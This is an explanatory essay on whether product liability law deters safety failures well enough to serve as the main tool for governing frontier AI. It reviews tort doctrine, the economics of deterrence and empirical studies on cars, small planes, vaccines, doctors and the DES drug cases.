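# Does product liability deter safety failures well enough to govern frontier AI?

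## How liability is meant to make a company careful

Product liability is the part of tort law that makes companies pay for injuries their products cause. Tort law covers civil wrongs for which the injured person can sue for money. Product liability applies to almost anything a business sells, from soft drinks to pickup trucks. The payment compensates the victim and should also help prevent future injuries, because a company that expects to pay for harm has a reason to spend money on preventing it. Economists call that extra care deterrence.

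Some legal scholars now want to govern frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the agents built on them, mainly through deterrence. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) argued against Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, who saw tort law mostly as a "gap-filler" until real regulation arrives. Weil, a law professor, still held his view in February 2026. According to Harvard Law School's notice for one of his talks, *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026), he would defend liability as "the central pillar of AI governance." The proposal relies on a theory of company behavior that economists developed with water heaters and blasting contractors in mind, so it will work only to the extent that the theory also fits AI companies.

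### The law in outline

American judges built most of tort law case by case, and most of it is state law. *The Economics of U.S. Tort Liability* (Beider and Elliott, 2003), a primer for the Congressional Budget Office, estimates that about 95 percent of tort suits go to state courts. Very few suits reach a verdict. In federal district courts, 97 percent of the tort cases that ended in fiscal year 2000 did so before a verdict, usually in a private settlement. So the company payouts that economists discuss are mostly settlements, which both sides priced by guessing what a court would do.

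Courts use two main standards. Under negligence, which is the normal rule between strangers, the injured person has to show that the defendant took less than reasonable care. Under strict liability, which is the exception, the defendant pays for the harm it caused whether or not it was careless. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* illustrates strict liability with a neighbor's pet tiger that bites off your hand. The neighbor owes you for the hand even if he took reasonable precautions, because keeping a tiger is "abnormally dangerous."

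A separate rule applies to products. Before the 1960s, a person hurt by a product had to prove negligence, which was hard, or sue for breach of warranty, which paid only for repair or replacement. In 1965 the American Law Institute, a private body whose summaries of the law many courts follow, endorsed strict liability for anyone in the business of selling a product in a defective and unreasonably dangerous condition. Most states adopted the rule, under which a plaintiff does not have to prove carelessness. Today, according to the Congressional Research Service, a plaintiff generally has to prove that a commercial seller sold the product, that it was defective when sold, and that the defect caused an injury.

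Much therefore depends on what counts as "defective." The Institute's 1998 revision, reprinted in CALI's *Product Liability Based on Dangerous or Defective Condition*, recognizes three kinds of defect, and *Economic Analysis of Products Liability* (Daughety and Reinganum, 2010) gives a real case of each. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the product's intended design, such as a mouse in a bottled drink. A product has a design defect when a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risks and its absence leaves the product not reasonably safe. The standard example is the Ford Pinto, whose fuel tank sat where a moderate rear-end collision could make it explode. The same test applies to a warning defect, with better instructions or warnings in place of a better design. The example is a hazardous product whose label gave too little warning.

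Only manufacturing defects are subject to strict liability in the full sense. A review in Jotwell, a journal about legal scholarship, points out that the 1998 revision of the Restatement of Torts holds designs and warnings to a lower standard, "reasonably safe." Daughety and Reinganum class both as negligence.

The distinction between manufacturing and design defects can decide a case. When a new Ford F-350 went out of control in Austin and hit two parked cars, a jury found a manufacturing defect and awarded the owner $215,380. In 2007 the Texas Supreme Court ordered a new trial because the trial judge had not told the jurors that a manufacturing defect requires a deviation from Ford's own specifications. Without that instruction, the jurors might have been faulting the truck's design, and a design claim requires proof of a safer alternative. A company's big safety decisions affect every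 unit it sells, so they mostly fall under the design test, which is more forgiving to the company.

To prove causation, the plaintiff has to show that the injury would not have happened without the defect, and that the defect was a "proximate" cause, which rules out freak accidents and coincidences. *Economic Analysis of Accident Law* (Shavell, 2002), the standard statement of the economic theory, gives the example of a speeding bus that is hit by a falling tree. The tree would have missed if the bus had not been speeding, but speeding doesn't make falling trees any more likely to hit buses, so the bus company is not liable.

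When causation is uncertain, courts traditionally hold a defendant liable only if it more likely than not caused the harm. This rule can badly distort incentives when several firms sell the same harmful product and nobody can tell whose unit hurt whom. A firm with 20 percent of the market is never the probable cause and pays nothing, while a firm with 60 percent pays for its own victims and everyone else's. In suits over the drug DES, which many companies made, some courts instead held each maker liable in proportion to its market share. Shavell shows that this approach restores the right incentive but leads to many more lawsuits.

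A defendant who loses owes compensatory damages, which cover the victim's loss. A court can add punitive damages to punish or deter. After McDonald's coffee scalded a customer, a jury awarded $2.7 million in punitive damages, which the trial court cut to $480,000, three times the compensatory award. When many people have similar claims, a class action combines them into one case, which matters most when each claim is too small to justify hiring a lawyer. In a recall, the manufacturer repairs or withdraws products it has already sold, either by choice or because a regulator orders it. Recalls don't help people who are already hurt, but they can prevent further injuries.

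### The calculation

Shavell assumes that a company minimizes its total costs. In his simplest example, an accident would cause a loss of 100. The chance of an accident is 15 percent with no care, 10 percent with moderate care, which costs 3, and 8 percent with high care, which costs 6. Adding the cost of care to the expected loss gives 15 for no care, 13 for moderate and 14 for high. Moderate care is therefore best for society, even though high care is safer, because moving from moderate to high care costs 3 more and reduces expected losses by only 2. A company that pays for every accident faces these same totals and chooses moderate care out of self-interest, while one that never pays for accidents chooses no care.

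Real companies sit between those extremes, because victims don't always sue or win and because a company can't pay out more than it has. Its expected payout is therefore:

*chance of harm × chance of being held liable × the smaller of the harm and the company's assets*

The company compares the cost of a precaution with how much it would lower this number. Suppose a $10 million precaution would cut the chance of a $2 billion harm from 2 percent to 1 percent. Society gains 1 percent of $2 billion, or $20 million, which is twice the cost, so the precaution is worth taking. The company's own gain depends on the other two terms.

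| Chance of being held liable | Company's assets | Company's saving | Takes the $10 million precaution? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $2 billion or more | $20 million | Yes |
| 30% | $2 billion or more | $6 million | No |
| 100% | $500 million | $5 million | No |
| 30% | $500 million | $1.5 million | No |

The company in this example acts without malice and calculates correctly, yet it skips a precaution that would have saved society twice its cost.

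But liability doesn't have to be perfect to work. This precaution returns two dollars for every dollar spent, so the company would still take it if courts held it liable a little over half the time, or if liability were certain and the company had a little over $1 billion to lose. A precaution that returned twenty dollars for every dollar spent would be worth taking even in the bottom row of the table, where the company bears only 7.5 percent of the harm. As liability weakens, companies give up the expensive precautions with thinner margins first, but weak liability can still get them to make cheap, obvious fixes.

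The table assumes strict liability. Negligence can give a company more reason to take precautions, because a company that meets the standard of care owes nothing. Suppose courts treat the $10 million precaution as part of reasonable care. Without it, the company faces a 2 percent chance of a $2 billion harm and a 30 percent chance of having to pay for that harm, so its expected liability is $12 million. With it, the company's expected liability is zero. The precaution now saves more than it costs, so the company takes it, even though the chance of having to pay for a negligent harm is still only 30 percent. But a negligent company should pay only for accidents the missing precaution would have prevented, a point Shavell credits to Mark Grady and Marcel Kahan. Here that is half of the accidents, so the precaution again saves only $6 million, less than its cost. How much negligence helps therefore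 depends on whether courts can tell the preventable accidents from the rest, and Shavell thinks they often can't.

In other respects negligence is the weaker rule. A court has to work out what the company did and what it should have done, whereas under strict liability it only has to establish the cause and size of the loss. Under negligence, the company therefore has little reason to take precautions that a court can't observe. The problem is worst for safety research, because failing to investigate a hazard leaves no trace of the missed opportunity, and investigating it may create evidence that is later used to hold the company liable. A later chapter of the Congressional Budget Office primer raises the same concern, that companies may avoid safety research for fear of the paper trail.

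Negligence also doesn't limit the scale of an activity, because courts never find a firm liable for producing too much. Shavell imagines a product that costs 10 to make, plus 2 for precautions, and still causes an expected 3 in accident losses. Under strict liability the price is 15. Under negligence the careful firm owes nothing and charges 12, so a customer who values the product at 13 buys it, although it costs society 15. This hardly matters for ordinary goods, but it matters a lot for activities that remain dangerous even when everyone is careful. Weil counts frontier AI development among them.

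### Correcting for the times a company escapes

When a company pays for only some of the harm it causes, the standard correction is for a court to multiply damages by one over the chance of being held liable. In the example, that is $2 billion divided by 0.3, or about $6.7 billion. Thirty percent of that is $2 billion, so the precaution again saves the company $20 million and the company takes it. Beider and Elliott give the example of a maker of defective bolts. If nobody recognizes the bolt's role in four out of five accidents, the maker has to expect five times the damages in the fifth.

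In *Punitive Damages*, Polinsky and Shavell (1998) base their theory of deterrence on this correction, arguing that courts should ordinarily award punitive damages "if, and only if, an injurer has a significant chance of escaping liability." They make an exception for malicious acts that the injurer enjoys. A company that was certain to be held liable needs no multiplier, however badly it behaved, and adding one would push it into wasteful precautions.

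American courts award punitive damages for malice, outrageous conduct or conscious disregard of others, and they consider how reprehensible and how rich the defendant was, rather than correcting for the chance that it escapes liability. In 2003 the Supreme Court required punitive damages to be "both reasonable and proportionate to the amount of harm," and in *Exxon Shipping Co. v. Baker* it capped them at the level of compensatory damages in maritime cases. The Court based that cap on the median ratio in past verdicts, and *Punitive Damages by Numbers* attacks the statistics behind it. The full correction in the example needs punitive damages of about 2.3 times the compensatory award, well over such a cap. The capped award would still be enough to make the company take the precaution, because $4 billion in total damages makes it worth $12 million to the company. If the chance of being held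 liable fell to 20 percent, the capped award would make the precaution worth only $8 million, and the company would skip it.

The multiplier also has practical weaknesses. It requires an estimate of how often similar harms escape notice, and unnoticed harms are hard to count. It also depends on the company having enough money. A company with $3 billion could pay for the harm itself but not the multiplied award, so at a 30 percent chance of liability the precaution saves it only $9 million. Polinsky and Shavell concede that shareholders and customers usually pay the award, while the employees who made the bad decision may hardly be affected.

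### Four tests

Whether the calculation will discipline a real company comes down to four questions, best asked in this order:

1. Does liability add anything to what markets and regulators already do?
2. Will anyone discover the harm and trace it to the company?
3. Will the company act on what it knows?
4. Can it pay?

Buyers punish some carelessness without any help from courts. Suppose the expected accident losses from Shavell's product are 9 without the 2 spent on care, instead of 3 with it. If customers know this and there is no liability, the careless version costs them 19 in total (a price of 10 plus 9 in expected losses) and the careful one costs 15 (a price of 12 plus 3), so the careless firm loses its customers. In the idealized market that Daughety and Reinganum analyze, where buyers can see how careful each firm is, having no liability works best because the firms are already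 careful and lawsuits cost money.

By the best figures Beider and Elliott could find, victims who filed claims received 46 cents of each dollar of the tort system's direct costs, and the rest went to lawyers and insurance expenses. They conclude that the case for tort liability has to rest on deterrence or fairness, because it is such an expensive way to compensate people.

The argument that market pressure makes companies careful fails when buyers can't judge a product's risk, which Shavell thinks is usual for cars, drugs and machines. It fails completely when the victims never bought the product. Regulators may already address some of the risks that the market doesn't, and where a rule requires a precaution, the threat of a lawsuit may change little.

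Discovery and tracing determine the chance of being held liable, and ability to pay determines the last term of the formula. The formula leaves out whether the company will act on the result, because Shavell's theory assumes it will. Somebody inside the company has to know about the hazard, do the calculation and have the authority to spend the $10 million. In a large firm those can be three people who never talk to each other, and the company may then fail to act in its own interest even though the threat of liability is real.

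### Three kinds of harm from AI

Frontier AI can do harm in ways that look very different once they go through these tests.

Some of the harm AI can cause is ordinary. For example, an AI health assistant might tell a patient to take ten times the correct dose of a drug, putting him in the hospital. He would know he was hurt, there would be a record of the advice, and the developer could afford to pay his bills. Proving a defect might still be difficult, but the case would resemble one about a badly labeled drug.

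Weil worries most about rare catastrophic harm. Suppose a model helps a small group make and release a pathogen that kills a hundred thousand people. Most of the victims never used the model, so market pressure did not protect them, and no developer could pay for the deaths. Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* argues that most of the expected harm from AI lies in scenarios like this, where compensation is not feasible. Lawyers and economists call a risk uninsurable when the harm would be too large for the company and its insurers to cover together. Liability then gives companies too little incentive to take precautions that matter only in a disaster. Shavell's example is an extra concrete shell around a reactor core, which does nothing for small accidents and so saves the plant's owner very little in expected damages.

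Diffuse harm spreads over so many people, or has so many causes, that no one has a practical claim. Suppose criminals use several companies' models to write scam messages, and banks cover their losses by charging fifty million customers an extra $4 a year, or $200 million in total. No customer will sue over $4, and a class action would still have to show which model wrote which message. The loss is also purely financial, and the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023) notes that courts have generally been less willing to hear negligence claims for such losses than for injury or property damage. On these facts, the developers can expect to pay close to nothing, even though they could easily afford to pay.

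## Checking the record: has liability made products safer?

Economists have tried since at least the 1970s to determine whether liability adds anything to what markets and regulators already do. They have examined records on car crashes, small planes, vaccines, hospitals and company boards, and most have not found a clear answer. Liability may have very little effect, or it may have a fair amount that can't be detected in the available statistics.

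### Why the effect is hard to see

The United States has been getting safer for a century, through every change in its tort law. Motor vehicle deaths fell from 33.38 per 10,000 vehicles in 1913 to 1.51 in 2008 (Viscusi 2012, *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer?*). Strict product liability arrived about halfway through that period, so simply comparing 1960 with 2008 would credit it with a decline that began long before. Buyers and regulators were also pushing carmakers to make safer cars. Electronic stability control, which helps prevent skids and rollovers, was on many new cars before federal regulators required it, apparently because customers wanted it.

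Accident statistics also combine accidents that liability might prevent with many that it can't. Suppose defects cause 5 percent of the accidents involving some product, and liability prevents a fifth of those. Total accidents then fall by 1 percent, which is too little to distinguish from normal year-to-year variation.

The obvious way to measure liability's effect would be an experiment in which some companies, chosen at random, face lawsuits and others don't. No legislature is going to run one, so researchers look for a natural experiment, a change in the law that affects some people and not others. Suppose State A caps the damages patients can win from doctors and State B doesn't. Deaths from medical errors then fall from 50 to 47 per 100,000 patients in State A, and from 50 to 45 in State B. Without the cap, deaths in State A would probably have fallen by five as well, so the comparison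 suggests that the cap caused two additional deaths per 100,000 patients. Someone looking only at State A would miss this, because deaths there fell after the cap.

The method works only if injuries in the two states would otherwise have followed the same trend, and legislatures don't change liability law at random. Viscusi counts 12 states that passed laws to contain liability costs in 1985, 22 in 1986 and another 12 in 1987, after insurers sharply raised their rates and in some cases refused coverage. A state in the middle of an insurance crisis may differ from its neighbors in other ways that affect how many people get hurt.

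### The case that liability adds little

Polinsky and Shavell, the best-known skeptics of product liability, helped build the theory of deterrence. In *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (2010), they accept that the threat of damages can make a company more careful. They ask how much more careful, given what buyers and regulators already demand, and whether the improvement is worth the legal costs.

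Buyers can sharply cut their purchases after a product causes harm. Tylenol's share of its market fell from 35 to 5 percent in 1982 after seven people died from contaminated capsules. Odwalla, a juice company, lost 90 percent of its sales in 1996 after an E. coli outbreak killed one customer and sickened about sixty. Polinsky and Shavell expect pressure from buyers to be strongest for widely sold products, because reporters and regulators pay attention to a popular car but not to a space heater from a small local factory.

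They admit that buyers react weakly when a harm is rare, delayed, concealed or hard to trace. Victims also struggle to win lawsuits over such harms. Polinsky and Shavell make a similar point about a lawnmower shield that stops flying stones. If buyers and regulators don't know the shield is worth having, a court may not know either.

For hard evidence they turn to three industries in which lawsuits multiplied during the 1970s and 1980s.

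The first case is small private planes. Manufacturers' spending on liability claims, including legal defense, rose from $24 million in 1976 to $210 million in 1986. The rate of fatal accidents had been falling for decades, and it fell more slowly after lawsuits increased sharply. This slowdown is weaker evidence against liability than it seems, because accident rates naturally fall more slowly once the easy improvements have been made. Robert Martin, who drew the comparison, had also represented the manufacturer Beech Aircraft before Congress when the industry sought protection from lawsuits.

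Makers of the vaccine against diphtheria, whooping cough and tetanus faced an average of two lawsuits a year from 1978 to 1980 and 217 a year from 1985 to 1987, yet the vaccine stayed essentially the same. Liability raised its price twentyfold, and over a million fewer preschool children got vaccinated. Legal costs came to about five dollars for every dollar that victims received.

For cars, Polinsky and Shavell rely on John Graham, who tested statistically whether the growth of litigation between 1950 and 1988 had lowered the road death rate. He found no detectable effect.

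They weigh this small or invisible benefit against the cost of the system, which they estimate to be about as high as Beider and Elliott did. They compare it to a cash machine that charges $100 to withdraw $100. Some victims then have to give part of the money to their own health or property insurers, which had already covered the loss. If victims keep only half of what they receive, the system costs two dollars for every dollar they keep.

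Polinsky and Shavell conclude that product liability is "often unwarranted" for widely sold, well-regulated products. They think the case for it is stronger when a product sells in small numbers, and stronger still when a company injures strangers, such as fishermen harmed by an oil spill. Most victims of a pathogen built with an AI model's help would also be strangers to the model's developer, so even these skeptics leave room for liability in the scenario that worries Weil most.

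### The objections

The law professors Goldberg and Zipursky replied in the same volume of the *Harvard Law Review* with *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law*. They complain that their opponents demand statistical proof that lawsuits improve safety, yet accept anecdotes about markets and give regulators the benefit of the doubt. Markets can also be slow to respond to dangerous products. By their account, defective Firestone tires probably killed several hundred people over several years before the recall.

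Goldberg and Zipursky also doubt that market pressure and regulation would stay the same without lawsuits. A lawsuit may uncover the documents a reporter needs for a story, and the story may prompt a regulator to act. In that case, some of what looks like market pressure or regulation began as litigation. And they ask why, if liability and regulation do duplicate each other, liability should be the one to go.

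Goldberg and Zipursky's most damaging objection is that none of the industry studies tries to determine "how safe products would be in a world without any tort law." American manufacturers were already liable for negligence before the 1960s, and the studies cover the later move to stricter liability and the surge of lawsuits that came with it.

Polinsky and Shavell (2010) reply in *A Skeptical Attitude About Product Liability Is Justified* that much of this attacks a straw man. They had never proposed abolishing liability for all widely sold products, and they had said that its effect on safety was likely to be small, not that it was zero. They also point out that Goldberg and Zipursky cite no study showing that product liability reduced accident rates.

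One argument uses the studies of stricter liability to assess the negligence law that preceded it. Suppose negligence law gets a manufacturer to take one precaution, but courts applying it don't require a second that is also worth taking. Stricter liability should then get the manufacturer to take the second as well, and accidents should fall. The studies found no such fall. On this argument, if tightening the law achieved nothing, it is hard to believe that the older, looser law had achieved much.

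This holds only if the second precaution prevents about as much harm as the first. If negligence suits had already pushed manufacturers to make the cheap fixes that prevent most injuries, only expensive fixes with little benefit would remain, and a ninefold rise in liability costs would barely change accident rates. Some of Viscusi's research fits that pattern. He and Michael Moore found that moderate liability costs go along with more spending on product research, while very high costs go along with less. The industry studies are therefore decent evidence that adding liability to an existing system does little, but much weaker evidence about the effect of introducing liability where a company has faced hardly any.

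### What managers report

Researchers can also study whether lawsuits change companies by asking the people who run them. Schwartz (1994), in *Reality in the Economic Analysis of Tort Law*, gathered this kind of testimony along with the statistics. He rejected the strong claim that tort law deters as thoroughly as economists' models predict. He thought it mostly right to make the moderate claim that tort law deters a meaningful amount, but considerably less than the models predict. People on both sides tend to treat these two claims as one.

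Some of his evidence comes from surveys. In 1987 the Conference Board, a business research group, published a survey of risk managers at 232 large corporations. About 32 percent said that product liability had led their company to make a design safer, and 37 percent said that it had improved their labels. A second survey went to 2,000 chief executives, but only about 270 replied. Of those, 35 percent reported making products safer because of lawsuits they had actually faced, but 36 percent had dropped product lines and 30 percent had decided against launching a new product. The survey can't show how dangerous the dropped products were, so we can't tell from it whether dropping them counts as a success.

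Polinsky and Shavell set surveys of this kind aside because they don't measure accidents, and there are other reasons to be wary. Goldberg and Zipursky cite interviews with executives of large manufacturers, published in 1983, as evidence that liability influences design more than regulation or reputation does. But Schwartz noticed that the study's summary overstated its findings, since liability had significantly improved the safety of designs at only one of the nine companies.

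His individual cases are more persuasive because the timing is hard to explain otherwise. A stretch of the Pacific Coast Highway near Santa Monica had a history of head-on crashes, and for years the city and local property owners had urged the state to separate the lanes. In 1983 a jury awarded $2.1 million to the widow of a driver who had died there. Days later the state announced it would build a 1,200-foot barrier. After a jury awarded $78 million over a collision, Domino's Pizza dropped its thirty-minute delivery promise and acknowledged that the verdict had influenced the decision.

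A supermarket chain's risk manager told Schwartz that senior managers usually approved money for a safety measure when he could point to a recent claim it would have prevented. If he argued instead that customers would appreciate the measure, they often found the benefit too vague. Even in the study of small planes that Polinsky and Shavell treat as evidence against liability, Schwartz found a remark that successful lawsuits had led manufacturers to write better flight manuals, which helped pilots fly more safely.

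None of these changes would be visible in national accident figures. People also remembered these cases because something changed, and Schwartz collected plenty in which nothing did. Modern product liability law was fully in force when Shiley, a medical device company, learned of a design problem in its artificial heart valve. Yet Shiley seems to have neither redesigned the valve nor warned doctors, and more than 300 people died.

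### What happened when the law changed

Researchers have since studied the effects of many more changes in the law. In *Does Tort Deter?*, van Rooij and Brownlee (2021) brought together the existing reviews of that work and found the evidence inconclusive in every field but one. For product liability, they found only a 1992 review of two studies. Most of the evidence on whether tort law deters harm therefore comes from studies of doctors, company directors and drivers.

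Doctors are the best-studied group. Many states have capped the damages that patients can win for pain and suffering. If liability makes doctors careful, care should get worse after a cap. Six of the eight studies of these caps found no link to the quality of care, whether measured by deaths in hospital, avoidable admissions or injuries during birth. Five of the six studies of caps on total damages also found no link. The sixth linked these caps to a 13 percent fall in deaths among bladder cancer patients, the reverse of what deterrence theory predicts.

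Doctors do seem to respond to the threat of lawsuits. Some studies found that caps on damages reduced the number of unnecessary tests, which doctors order to protect themselves in court. But the threat may be too loosely connected to actual mistakes to prevent them. According to one review that van Rooij and Brownlee cite, only 2 to 3 percent of patients injured by negligence file a claim, and about half of those receive any money. A negligent doctor therefore has a roughly 1 to 1.5 percent chance of having to pay. Because payment is already so rare, capping it is a weak test of deterrence.

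Changes in drivers' liability offer a cleaner test of whether liability prevents accidents. Some states and countries have adopted "no-fault" insurance, under which an injured person claims from an insurer and the driver who caused the crash is no longer liable for those losses. Six studies found that fatal accidents then rose by 2 to 15 percent. Five others found no effect, including the one that looked at the widest range of accidents.

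The exception is the liability of company directors and senior executives to their own shareholders. Executives can buy insurance against such suits, and seven studies found that those with more of it took more risks with shareholders' money. One followed 72 companies that went public between 1992 and 1996 and found that the more coverage managers had bought, the worse the shares did over the next three years. But managers choose how much insurance to buy, and those who knew their shares were overpriced had reason to buy more, so the insurance may be a sign of bad behavior more than a cause of it. Shareholders are also better placed than most victims to bring a claim, because they can see their loss in the share price and know whom to sue.

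The best natural experiment involving a product comes from small planes. The economist Alex Tabarrok recounts in Marginal Revolution's *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (2013) that by the early 1990s, manufacturers could be sued over practically any aircraft they had ever built. The General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994 ended their liability for accidents in small planes more than 18 years old. Normally, after a change like this, the maker may alter the product and customers may alter how they use it. These planes had been built long before, so only their owners and pilots could react.

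*Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (Helland and Tabarrok, 2012) used the 18-year cutoff to study how owners responded when manufacturers were no longer liable for their planes. After the cutoff, a plane became less likely to crash. In a passage quoted by Mother Jones' *The Odd Case of Liability and Small Airplanes* (2013), the paper puts the drop at about 13.6 percent and attributes most of it to modest changes in how much and how people flew. Owners apparently became more cautious when they could no longer count on suing the manufacturer. Economists call the opposite tendency, being careless because someone else will pay, moral hazard.

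The study's design is strong, but its result is narrow. The law exempted manufacturers from liability for planes they could no longer redesign, so the result tells us almost nothing about how much care they put into new ones. Pilots also have far more control over their own safety than most consumers do. And some of the safety gain came from people flying less, which is a loss to those who like to fly.

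A 2007 study by Paul Rubin and Joanna Shepherd found that state laws limiting liability reduced accidental deaths, the opposite of what deterrence would predict. The study compared states with and without such laws from 1981 to 2000, excluding motor vehicle deaths. By Viscusi's summary, the laws led to 24,000 fewer deaths overall, or about 1,200 a year. Rubin and Shepherd's explanation is that liability raises the prices of goods and services that keep people safe, so people buy fewer of them.

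That could be true of some products, and the vaccine is an obvious candidate. But the dilution problem is severe when the study is used to measure deterrence, because many accidental deaths have nothing to do with anything a company sold. The study also assumes that the states that limited liability would otherwise have followed the same trend as the rest. One study of this kind can't support Viscusi's interpretation that "Reductions in liability costs enhance safety."

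These results are compatible because liability has several effects, some of which can offset others. Suppose the threat of lawsuits leads ladder manufacturers to add a brace that saves 30 lives a year. The brace and the legal costs make ladders more expensive, so some people keep using old ones, and 20 of them die. Others climb less carefully because they expect compensation, and 10 of them die. The death toll is unchanged, so a researcher who has only the totals will report that liability had no effect, even though the manufacturers responded as Shavell's theory predicts.

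Helland and Tabarrok isolated the users' part of that sum, and Rubin and Shepherd believe prices explain their own results. Neither study measured the manufacturers' part, which matters most for governing AI developers through liability. The users' part may also be smaller when the victims never used the product, since they had no chance to use it more carefully.

### Car defects and recalls

Car defects can help separate the effects of the three pressures, because an investigator can trace what happened before the manufacturer acted. In addition to his statistical work, Graham examined five disputes, over the Ford Pinto's fuel tank, Ford transmissions, the roll bar on a Jeep, airbags and seat belts, and all-terrain vehicles. According to Polinsky and Shavell, he found that manufacturers responded mainly to worries about their reputation and to pressure from regulators.

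The Pinto shows how hard it can be to separate the causes of a safety improvement. Press coverage of the fires hurt Ford's reputation, and the federal road safety agency opened a formal investigation and tightened its rules on fuel tanks in 1977. Ford then modified older Pintos that the new rules didn't cover. Polinsky and Shavell see this as a sign that liability wasn't the motive, since the repairs could have looked like an admission of guilt and brought more lawsuits. But leaving the cars unrepaired could also have led to lawsuits, so a company concerned only with damages might have made the same repairs. It is also hard to call the repairs fully voluntary, since the regulator had just investigated the defect.

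Both sides of the Harvard debate quote Graham accurately. He wrote that liability contributed to most of the improvements he studied and sometimes made them happen sooner. He also wrote that it was never necessary, because something else would eventually have produced the same change.

Lawsuits can save lives even when they only speed up a repair the company would eventually have made anyway. If a defect kills 20 people a year and lawsuits bring the repair forward by three years, they save 60 lives. But 20 deaths a year would be too few to detect among the tens of thousands on American roads, which may be why Graham's case studies and his statistics seem to support different conclusions.

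The most dramatic figures are for reputational damage. Firestone's worldwide tire sales dropped by half right after its recall. Audi sold 74,000 cars in the United States in 1985 and fewer than 23,000 in 1988, after reports that its cars accelerated on their own. A federal study later attributed the acceleration to the drivers. So buyers can punish a carmaker severely for a defect that may not exist, and for years they did not react to a real one in Firestone's tires. A manufacturer that expects a recall to halve its sales also has a strong reason to delay it.

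Investors react to lawsuits as well. Viscusi and Joni Hersch compared companies' share prices around key dates in 29 product liability cases with those of similar companies. Prices fell significantly when a court awarded damages, and they also fell when newspapers reported a pending suit. This makes it hard to argue that companies can ignore litigation. But a fall in share price reflects damages, legal fees and the customers investors expect the company to lose, so even here the effect of the lawsuit can't be separated from the effect of the bad publicity.

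The evidence for regulation is more direct. One analysis of fatal crashes from 1975 to 1978 concluded that new federal standards had saved as many as 9,200 lives. A similar estimate exists for lawsuits, but it covers bars rather than carmakers. According to one study that Schwartz cites, making bars liable for serving drunk customers saves between 800 and 4,000 lives a year on the roads. Graham recommended giving consumers better safety information and reviving the federal regulator. He also suggested changing liability law to give companies that promptly fix design defects a defense in court and to end secret settlements. Both changes would reward manufacturers for disclosing defects, which buyers and regulators could then act on.

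### Reading an inconclusive record

A finding of no effect is more informative when the study could have detected a small one. If a study could have detected a 1 percent drop in accidents and found none, liability probably does little to prevent them, but the same result means very little if the study would have missed any drop under 20 percent. Most of the product studies seem closer to the second case. Graham concluded only that any benefit was "too small and subtle to be detected" in his data. Van Rooij and Brownlee, who are careful about this, conclude that "we do not know" whether tort deters.

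The implications of that answer depend on who bears the burden of proof. Goldberg and Zipursky think it absurd to abolish a body of law because social scientists can't measure its benefits, and they doubt that any other body of law would pass the same test. Polinsky and Shavell reply that courts never had good evidence for expanding product liability, so a skeptic doesn't need much evidence to challenge it.

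The burden of proof looks different for AI. Someone who wants AI developers to face the same liability as carmakers can accept an uncertain record, because regulators and market pressure would still help protect the public. Making liability the main safeguard would be justified only if something close to Schwartz's strong claim were true, and there is very little support for that in the record. His moderate claim has survived, largely because of individual cases, and it would justify using liability to speed up repairs and expose hazards that regulators have missed.

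Whether liability deters may also depend on how likely claims are to succeed. Criminologists, whose research van Rooij and Brownlee recommend to people who study tort law, have found that the certainty of punishment matters more than its severity. Some think punishment starts to deter only when its likelihood reaches 25 to 40 percent, depending on the crime. In a laboratory game in which students could claim damages from players who harmed them, ordinary compensation didn't keep people cooperating. Cooperation improved only when claims were likely enough to succeed or when damages were tripled.

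Students playing for small sums are a poor proxy for a car company, and a threshold for crime may not carry over to corporate lawsuits. Still, the pattern fits the evidence on doctors, who almost never pay for their negligence and whose care mostly didn't change when legislatures capped damages. It also fits the evidence on shareholders, who can see their losses and know who made the decision.

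## Will the harm be discovered and traced? Lawsuits over drugs

People injured by a drug, unlike shareholders, often can't tell that anyone has harmed them. A disease caused by a drug may appear years later and look the same as it does in people who never took the drug. Lawsuits over drugs are therefore a good test of whether liability deters harm that surfaces slowly and that victims can't easily trace.

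### What delay and doubt do to the incentive

Suppose a drug will do $1 billion of harm as soon as it goes on sale, but nobody will recognize the cause for ten years, and the victims will then have a 20 percent chance of proving it. A company that can earn 7 percent a year on its money needs about $508 million today to pay $1 billion in ten years. Multiplying that by 20 percent gives an expected cost of about $102 million, so the company has no financial reason to spend more than that on preventing the harm. At a discount rate of 3 percent instead of 7, the expected cost is $149 million, and at 12 percent it is $64 million. To restore the full incentive at 7 percent, a court would have to multiply the damages by five and add ten years of interest, for a total of about $9.8 billion.

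Delay matters less when the injury itself happens late, because society also gives distant harms somewhat less weight. But companies usually discount the future more steeply than the public would. If a company discounts at 7 percent a year and the public would use 3 percent, the company gives a harm ten years away about two-thirds of the weight it should.

The managers who approve the drug may give the future cost of lawsuits even less weight. If 15 percent of them leave their jobs each year, only about one in five will still be there when the company has to pay.

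The 20 percent chance of proof isn't far-fetched, because a plaintiff has to prove two things about causation. One is that the drug can cause the disease, which a study of thousands of patients can establish. The other is that it caused this plaintiff's case, which such a study usually can't. Suppose 100 out of 10,000 patients would have had a heart attack anyway, and a drug raises the number to 150. The drug caused a third of the heart attacks, but each of the 150 patients can show only a 33 percent chance that it caused his. Under the more-likely-than-not rule, they all lose. If the drug had raised the number to 250, each patient could show a 60 percent chance, and all 250 would win, including the 100 who would have had a heart attack without it. Some courts accordingly look for studies in which the drug at least doubled the risk. (State and local governments avoided part of this problem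 in the opioid cases by suing over their own costs.)

### DES and the missing manufacturer

Between 1941 and 1971, drug companies sold DES, a synthetic estrogen, to pregnant women to prevent miscarriages. Some of the daughters exposed in the womb developed a fast-spreading cancer of the vagina or cervix at least 10 or 12 years later. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the Supreme Court of California cited estimates that 1.5 to 3 million women took the drug and that hundreds or perhaps thousands of their daughters got the cancer.

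Judith Sindell, one of the daughters, had a malignant bladder tumor and blamed DES. She couldn't say which company had made the pills her mother took. About 200 companies used the same formula, pharmacists handed out whichever brand they had in stock, and the manufacturers kept no records of patients. Nearly every earlier suit to reach a decision had failed for this reason, and the trial court dismissed hers too.

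The Supreme Court of California had faced a simpler version of the problem in a 1948 case in which two hunters had fired carelessly toward a third man and one of them had hit him in the eye. It held both liable unless one could prove the shot wasn't his. That solution didn't fit Sindell's case, because only five companies were before the court and the one that had made her mother's pills might not be among them. The court also refused to hold every manufacturer liable for the whole industry's safety standards, partly because the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had shaped those standards.

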